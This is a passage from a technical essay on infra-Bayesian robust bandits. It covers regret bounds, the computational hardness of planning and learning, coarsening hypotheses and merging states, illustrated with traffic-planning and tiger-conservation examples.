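$$V^*-r(x,y)\;\le\;\lambda p_V(x,y)+\frac{c^2}{4\lambda}.$$

Over a block of $n$ rounds, the first term on the right adds up to $\lambda n p_V$, which the stopping rule keeps below $4\lambda$ regardless of the block's length. The second term adds about $1/\lambda$ per round. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of $V$, so there are about $q\log_2 T$ blocks, and total regret is of order $\lambda\log T+T/\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt T$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

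Kosoy and Pathak proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly by themselves. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to $\sqrt T$.

The constants are still large. In the disc example, the stated bound guarantees average regret below 1, half the range of the reward, only after about 2.6 trillion rounds. "Efficient" here describes how the resources needed grow with the size of the problem, so a learner can meet the definition and still be impractical.

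### How to choose the arm

Both learners have to solve a max-min problem at the start of each block. They want the arm with the best score, and each score is itself a minimum over outcomes. Trying every arm is impossible in a ball. Duality, which rewrites a minimum as a maximum over a new set of variables, removes the difficulty. For the second learner, the penalty equals

$$\lambda\,w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w=\max_z\Big[z\cdot w-\frac{z^{\mathsf T}Vz}{4\lambda}\Big].$$

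The score is now a minimum over $y$ of a maximum over $z$, and a minimax theorem allows the two to change places. For a fixed $z$, what remains is linear in $y$, and a linear function on a ball of radius 1 has a minimum with a simple formula. If $z$ splits into parts $z_0$, $z_X$ and $z_D$ that multiply 1, $x$ and $y$, the best score over all arms is

$$\max_{x,\,z}\Big[a\cdot x+z_0+z_X\cdot x-\|b+z_D\|-\frac{z^{\mathsf T}Vz}{4\lambda}\Big].$$

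The problem no longer contains a minimum, and the learner searches for $x$ and $z$ together. Replacing the norm with one more variable gives a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints. The first learner's problem takes a similar form with nine constraints.

The product $z_X\cdot x$ makes the problem non-convex, so a local search might stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. But Bienstock (2014), in *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem*, proved that such problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of quadratic constraints is fixed and one of them confines the variables to an ellipsoid. Here there are always six or nine quadratic constraints, whatever the dimensions of the arms and outcomes. The solution is approximate, but the running time grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Choosing an arm within $1/T$ of the best score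 in every block adds at most 1 to the total regret, so that accuracy is enough, and the learner can reach it in reasonable time.

### Small changes that make planning hard

Bienstock notes that even minimising a quadratic function over a ball becomes NP-hard once one adds arbitrary linear constraints. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time method for one would give such a method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Kosoy and Pathak show that their robust bandit is also close to the boundary between problems solvable in polynomial time and NP-hard ones.

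The first three hardness results concern planning, finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. If planning is hard, learning is too, because an efficient learner could be used to plan efficiently. The planner would run the learner against a simulated nature that always picks the worst outcome the hypothesis allows, then return the arm from a randomly chosen round. Low regret means most rounds use nearly optimal arms, so this arm is probably good. The argument only works if the worst outcome for a given arm is easy to compute, as it is in all three cases.

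When the equations are linear, planning means maximising a convex function. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the worst outcomes for two arms, the point halfway between them is allowed for the arm halfway between, so that arm guarantees no more than the average of what the two arms guarantee. There is therefore always a best arm on the boundary of the arm set. This is not a problem when the set is a ball, but a set with flat faces may have very many corners to check.

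In one of the hardness results the arms form a cube, with one coordinate between −1 and 1 for each vertex of a graph, while outcomes still lie in a ball. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis with the guaranteed value

$$-\sqrt{1-\gamma^2\sum_{\{i,j\}}(x_i-x_j)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant and the sum runs over the edges of the graph. At a corner of the cube, every coordinate is 1 or −1, which divides the vertices into two groups, and each edge between the groups adds 4 to the sum. The best arm therefore solves MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph so that as many edges as possible run between the two groups. The cube has only $2n$ faces but $2^n$ corners. Arms in a simplex are much easier. A simplex in $d_X$ dimensions has just $d_X+1$ corners, and the adversarial algorithm Exp3 can treat them as separate arms, with regret of order $\sqrt{d_XT}$ up to logarithms.

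Kosoy and Pathak get the same kind of hardness when the arms stay in a ball and the outcomes form a simplex. Suppose each vertex $i$ has two outcomes, "plus" and "minus", that each pay 1, and there is one blank outcome that pays 0. The hypothesis fixes the difference between the probabilities of plus and minus at $t_i(x)$, a linear function of the arm $x$. The expected reward is lowest when at most one of the two outcomes at each vertex has positive probability, so arm $x$ guarantees $\sum_i|t_i(x)|$. For any fixed pattern of signs, this sum is linear and the best arm is easy to find, but 50 vertices have about $10^{15}$ patterns, and the best one again solves MAX-CUT.

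This result matters more for applications than the one about cubes, because a simplex is the natural outcome space when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Simple constraints on those outcomes were among those with the best angles, so a hypothesis class can require relatively little data and still be computationally intractable. The hardness depends on a continuum of arms and a hypothesis with many simultaneous equations.

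In both constructions, the difficulty comes from worst-case reasoning. In an ordinary linear bandit, the expected reward is linear in the arm, so the best arm in a polytope is easy to find. The third result has a different source of difficulty. Arms and outcomes both lie in balls, but the coefficients of the outcome in the equations may depend on the arm, so each equation is trilinear, meaning linear separately in arm, hypothesis and outcome. The equations can then form products of the arm's coordinates, and the expected reward becomes a cubic polynomial whose maximum gives the size of the largest clique in a graph. Every credal set in this construction fixes the expected outcome completely, so the difficulty doesn't come from the width of the sets. The efficient learners, by contrast, handle sets that leave many directions entirely unconstrained.

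Trilinear equations are a special case of the linear robust bandits in Kosoy's thesis. Before the 2026 paper, Kosoy wrote in *linear infra bayesian bandits* that no efficient algorithm was known, probably because nobody had taken the time to find one. Kosoy was right about the case with two balls and fixed coefficients, but the whole class in the thesis has no efficient learner unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

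### Easy to plan, hard to learn

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak show this with an example on $n$ points, in which each arm and each hypothesis corresponds to a group of $k$ points. In every round the learner sees a mark between 0 and 1 for each pair of points. The hypothesis for group $U$ requires every pair inside $U$ to have mark 1 and leaves the other marks unrestricted. The reward for choosing group $A$ is the average mark of the pairs inside $A$. Planning is easy because a learner who knows that the hypothesis for $U$ is true can choose $U$ and earn 1.

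Suppose nature shows the same marks in every round, 1 for each pair of points joined in some graph and 0 for every other pair. If the graph contains a clique of $k$ points, the hypothesis for that clique is true and guarantees a reward of 1. Any other choice loses at least $2/(k(k-1))$ per round, which is 1/190 for $k=20$. A learner with low regret must therefore find a clique of $k$ points, which is NP-hard. The learner sees the whole graph in the first round, so more data would not help.

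In this example, finding a hypothesis that fits the data is already hard. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs an ordinary bandit, with one fixed reward per arm, in which fitting the data is also easy. One special arm has a reward whose digits encode a logical formula. Another $2^n$ arms correspond to the ways of assigning true or false to the formula's $n$ variables, and $2^n$ more are candidates for the best arm. If one candidate has a reward of 1, the arm for the first assignment that makes the formula true has a small reward that identifies that candidate. With unlimited computing, a learner can find the best arm in two trials by playing the special arm, working out the assignment and playing the matching arm. But working out the assignment means solving the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and guessing among $2^n$ candidates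 takes too long.

Brukhim and colleagues give fast algorithms for three tasks on this class: finding a reward function that fits past data, predicting the rewards of arms as they are played, and finding the best arm of a known reward function. The class still has no polynomial-time learner unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Kosoy and Pathak ask whether some natural set of subroutines, together with a planner, would guarantee an efficient learner for robust bandits. These three are not enough, because an ordinary bandit is a robust bandit with one distribution per arm, so the hardness result also applies to robust bandits.

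### Problems with states

An efficient learner already exists for small robust Markov decision processes, where actions affect later states, but it has the slower rate of $T^{2/3}$. The algorithm in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* does not need to solve a game, and its running time does not depend on how many moves the opponent has.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, which has regret of order $\sqrt T$, is inefficient because in every episode it optimises over all the remaining hypotheses. Planning with known credal sets is easier, since working backwards from the last step finds the best policy quickly if the worst distribution in each set is easy to compute. Appel and Kosoy asked in 2025 whether a polynomial-time algorithm could have regret of order $\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in the numbers of steps, states and actions. They cite one that does for zero-sum games, but it requires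 the learner to see the opponent's moves. The equivalent for an agent in the world would be seeing which distribution nature picked, which it normally doesn't. A later $\sqrt T$ algorithm by Liu and colleagues does not need to see the opponent's moves, but its running time grows with the number of its tables of state values.

Even a running time polynomial in the number of states is too long when a situation has many features, because thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states. A learner for such problems would need hypotheses with short descriptions, as the linear bandit has. Kosoy and Pathak suggest trying their techniques in Appel and Kosoy's more general framework. Any suitable class of hypotheses would have to keep planning easy, and the clique example shows that it would also need further structure.

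## How much each hypothesis should leave open

The designer of a hypothesis has to decide how much of the world to leave unspecified. A wider credal set is more likely to contain what the world actually does, and it often has fewer unknown parameters to learn. But the reward it guarantees is lower in every round, however long the agent learns.

### When detail pays for itself

The traffic planner relies on the total number of leisure trips and leaves open how they split between the beach and the cinema. A more detailed family of hypotheses could make the split depend on the weather, the films on show and the traffic-light settings, with an unknown coefficient for each. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for linear robust bandits is proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis vectors, so ten times as many coordinates would make the bound ten times as large if nothing else in it changed.

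Suppose, ignoring constants, that the detail raises regret from $2\sqrt T$ to $20\sqrt T$ and raises the best guaranteed reward by 0.05 per round. It pays for itself when

$$0.05\,T>18\sqrt T,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T>\Big(\frac{18}{0.05}\Big)^2=129{,}600.$$

A planner who sets the lights once a day would wait about 355 years for this, while one who sets them every minute would wait 90 days. If the detail added only 0.025 per round, both waits would be four times as long.

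Widening a set doesn't always make learning easier. Replacing "exactly" with "at least" widens every set in a class, but it made learning far slower when there were many unknown coefficients and a continuum of arms. The calculation above applies when the wider hypotheses have fewer unknowns.

### Including both

The designer can use both families. A detailed hypothesis and a coarse one that contains it can both be true. The agent can then aim for low regret against both, and if the detailed hypothesis is false, the coarse one still protects the agent.

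However, the larger class can have a worse regret bound. In Appel and Kosoy's bound for their E2D algorithm, the main term depends on the decision-estimation coefficient of the whole class, so the hardest hypotheses determine the bound for the easy ones too. The table shows the average reward that an agent with both families can count on, assuming that the coarse family guarantees 0.50 per round, the detailed one guarantees 0.55, and the agent has regret $20\sqrt T$ against each.

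| Rounds | Coarse family only | Both, detailed hypothesis true | Both, only coarse hypothesis true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| 129,600 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.444 |
| 1 million | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.480 |
| 100 million | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.498 |

Over a million rounds, adding the detailed family raises the guarantee by 0.032 if one of its members is true and lowers it by 0.018 if none is. A designer who gives probability $p$ to one of the members being true should add the family if $p>360/\sqrt T$, a threshold of 0.36 for a million rounds and 0.036 for 100 million. An agent with the detailed family already has the larger regret, so adding the coarse one as a fallback barely lowers its guarantee.

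These figures compare upper bounds, and an agent may do much better than its bound. In the choice between acting and waiting, hypothesis A lay inside hypothesis B, and adding A raised regret against B from 0 to at most 5. Adding hypotheses also makes estimation only slightly harder, since the bound on its error grows with the logarithm of their number. The larger increase in regret comes from exploration, when the detailed hypotheses recommend actions the agent would otherwise have had no reason to try.

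### Coarse versions of a simplicity prior

Someone still has to supply the hypotheses and their weights. Kosoy's proposal starts from a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. Ray Solomonoff's version, the best known, gives a weight of roughly $2^{-n}$ to a model whose shortest program has $n$ bits. No computer can calculate this prior's predictions exactly.

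In the discussion of *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy argued that a version with limits on computation "almost" works. It is intractable only because some problems are hard to solve though their solutions are easy to check. Kosoy took this as a reason to think a rich and tractable prior exists, but nobody has yet constructed one for infra-Bayesian agents.

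The proposal is to replace each exact model with a tractable hypothesis that contains it, and to give the hypothesis the model's weight. When several models share a hypothesis, their weights add. For example, suppose 1,000 exact models of a bit string each set every other bit to 0 and generate the rest with a different complicated program. The hypothesis "every other bit is 0" can replace all of them. If each model has a weight of one in a million, the hypothesis has a weight of one in a thousand.

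A simplicity prior over exact models can sometimes find such a regularity without any coarsening. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a 2011 result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about strings whose even bits are all the same and whose odd bits are arbitrary. Solomonoff's method eventually predicts the even bits with near certainty, even if the odd bits follow no computable pattern. If the even bits are random with a fixed bias, it is unknown whether the method's predictions always converge to the right probability. Matolcsi complains that this kind of result should be obvious, not a hard theorem. It is obvious for a credal set, because the set fixes the probability at the even positions and doesn't constrain the odd ones.

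Coarsening doesn't determine which tractable set to choose for each model. If hypotheses only had to be true and tractable, a designer could replace the entire prior with the vacuous hypothesis, which contains every model and is trivial to compute with. A useful rule would also have to preserve as much guaranteed value as possible, and the proposal has no general method for doing that.

### What a small weight costs

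The weights determine how much regret the agent may have against each hypothesis. As in the learning theorem for optimal policies, a bound of $\rho$ per round on prior-weighted regret becomes a bound of $\rho/\zeta_i$ for a hypothesis with weight $\zeta_i$. Under a prior of the form $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the description length in bits, each extra bit therefore doubles the bound. A weight of 1/1000 makes the bound 1,000 times larger than $\rho$. If $\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, offsetting that factor takes a million times as many rounds.

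This gives another way to compare a coarse hypothesis with a detailed one. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.00002, the coarse hypothesis has weight 1/10 and the detailed one has weight 1/1000. The bounds on regret per round are then 0.0002 for the coarse hypothesis and 0.02 for the detailed one. If both hypotheses are true, the detailed one improves the agent's guarantee only if its guaranteed value is higher by more than 0.0198.

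Dividing by the weight is a crude way to bound regret, and the bound for a low-weight hypothesis need not always be so large. In Appel and Kosoy's prediction market, the bettors for the hypotheses start with equal wealth, but the same argument works for unequal shares. If a hypothesis's bettor starts with a share $w$, the limit on the hypothesis's total estimation error becomes $\ln(1/(w\delta))$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails. With $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 6.9 for a share of 1/10 and 11.5 for a share of 1/1000, so a hundredfold smaller share raises it by only two thirds. But the agent must still explore for every hypothesis in the class, and unequal shares don't reduce the regret this adds.

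### Merging states

Gelb's *Crisp Supra Decision Processes* sets out a systematic way to make a hypothesis coarser for decision processes with states. It begins with a conservation group that looks after a population of Sumatran tigers. Each year the group either manages the population to prevent poaching or does nothing. With management, the probability of extinction within a year is 0.06. Without it, the probability depends on how well the core subpopulations are connected. The group's best estimates are 0.08 if connectivity is 50% and 0.2 if it is 25%. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes over time, so the hypothesis allows any probability from 0.08 to 0.2 when the group does nothing.

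The same hypothesis results from merging states. Suppose a full model has three states: extinct, well connected and poorly connected. Merging the last two leaves "extinct" and "extant". In general, let $c$ map each original state to its merged state, and let $c_*T(s',a)$ be the distribution over merged states that follows action $a$ in the original state $s'$. The credal set for a merged state $s$ is

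$$\tilde T(s,a)=\text{closed convex hull of }\{c_*T(s',a):\ c(s')=s\}.$$

For "extant" and "do nothing", the hull contains every extinction probability between 0.08 and 0.2. For "manage" it contains only 0.06.

If the full model is true, the merged one is too, because the next merged state follows a distribution in the set whatever the hidden connectivity is. A policy that guarantees some reward in the merged model therefore guarantees at least that reward in the full one.

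Suppose each year with tigers is worth 1 and managing costs 0.6 a year. With a yearly extinction probability of $p$, the population lasts $1/p$ years on average, counting the first year. Managing leaves a net value of 0.4 a year, so with $p=0.06$ it is worth $0.4/0.06\approx6.7$ in total.

| | Connectivity stays at 50% | Connectivity stays at 25% | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
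| Do nothing | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The merged hypothesis favours managing. An ordinary Markov model of the merged states would need a single extinction probability. With the midpoint, 0.14, it would predict that doing nothing is worth 7.1, so the group would do nothing and get only 5 if connectivity was low. No single probability would stay accurate for long, because a population that has survived for many years without management is probably well connected, and so at lower risk than it seemed at the start. The credal set allows for this because the probability can depend on the whole history.

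Caution also has a downside here. If connectivity is equally likely to be permanently high or permanently low, doing nothing is worth 8.75 on average. A group with good reason to believe those odds should use them instead of the range. The example also covers only planning. Extinction is a trap, so a group with one population cannot learn the probability by trying both options.

Raising the upper limit for doing nothing from 0.2 to 0.3 would widen the range further, but managing would still guarantee the group 6.7 and would still be the better choice. More generally, widening the sets for actions other than the best one leaves the best guaranteed value unchanged. The surrogate hypotheses for robust Markov decision processes rely on this. But with wider sets, outcomes of the other actions provide less evidence against the hypothesis, which can slow learning.

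### How much merging loses

Merging states that behave alike loses little value. Suppose that rewards depend only on the merged state and the action, and that values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for each action, the probability of any event about the next merged state differs by at most $\delta$ between states that the designer merges. Then assuming the worst member of the credal set lowers the expected value by at most $\delta$ at each step. By backward induction over an episode of $H$ steps, the guaranteed value of the merged process is at most $H\delta$ below the best value in the full one. With ten steps and $\delta = 0.005$, the loss is at most 0.05 per episode.

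In return, the agent has fewer states to learn about. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for episodic problems grows with the number of states as $S^{3/2}$. With ten steps per episode and four actions, merging twenty states into five reduces the bound on average regret over 100 million episodes from about 0.18 to 0.022, which more than offsets the loss of 0.05 from merging. The merged process has the better guarantee for up to about 980 million episodes. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

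Merging can also keep planning easy. If the full process has finitely many states, each merged credal set is a polytope whose corners come from the original states. The worst distribution is at a corner, so the planner only has to check the corners. This helps less when each merged state stands for billions of original ones, or when nobody can write down the full process. The designer must then state the credal sets directly, as the conservationists did with their range.

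### Realizability one level up

One can object that infra-Bayesian hypotheses only move the realizability problem from single environments to sets of environments. The agent no longer needs an exact model of the world, but its guarantees still require its class to contain a true hypothesis. A designer who cannot list every possible world may also fail to list the regularities that hold in the real one.

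Appel and Kosoy describe the new assumption as much weaker and more realistic. It is easy to verify that it is weaker. If every exact model in a class is replaced by a set that contains it, the new class has a true member whenever the old one did, and in many other worlds too. One of their examples is a self-driving car. Physical laws and common driving habits partly predict how other cars move, but individual drivers have quirks, and the objects within sensor range vary by day and place. An exact model has to get all of this right, while a coarse hypothesis can be true if it is right about the physics and the common habits.

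A designer can make sure that the class contains a true hypothesis by including the vacuous one. How much reward the best true hypothesis guarantees remains uncertain, so realizability becomes a matter of degree. When a detailed hypothesis fails, an agent with a good range of coarser ones falls back on the next best guarantee, while a Bayesian whose models are all false may have no guarantee. This does not solve the problem, because the true hypotheses in a class could easily all guarantee very little, and no theorem rules out Matolcsi's worry that useful ones would have to be unrealistically detailed.

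Coarse hypotheses must also be exactly true, since even a tiny violation after one possible history makes them false. This matters little with finitely many arms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an environment violates a hypothesis in $k$ rounds, the best arm's total reward falls at most $k$ short of its guarantee, and the adversarial algorithm Exp3 still earns nearly as much as that arm. Violations matter more for algorithms that discard hypotheses, such as IUCB and E2D. After a long enough run of violations, they may permanently drop a hypothesis that would have held from then on. A designer can guard against small errors by adding a margin to each set, though this slightly lowers the guarantee.

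### Which constraints to trust

The theory has no rule for which constraints belong in the class. Kosoy's regret bounds for imprecise bandits assume that the class is known in advance. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked how the agent's set of environments is determined. A prior can weight each set, but someone must first propose the sets.

Past data can help the designer, but they record only how the world behaved under the conditions that produced them. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an AI system that manages an investment portfolio while other traders study its past behaviour and try to profit from it. A price pattern that held for years may fail because the system began to trade on it. A constraint is safer if nothing in the environment can respond to the agent's reliance on it, or if the constraint already allows for every such response, as the traffic planner's hypothesis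 does by leaving the division of trips open.

This judgement matters more when the agent cannot recover from a mistake. If it can recover, the designer can include bold constraints alongside cautious ones and let experience eliminate those that fail. The conservationists cannot do this. Their range assumes that connectivity never falls below 25%, and if they did nothing because of that assumption, they might discover it was wrong only after the tigers were gone.
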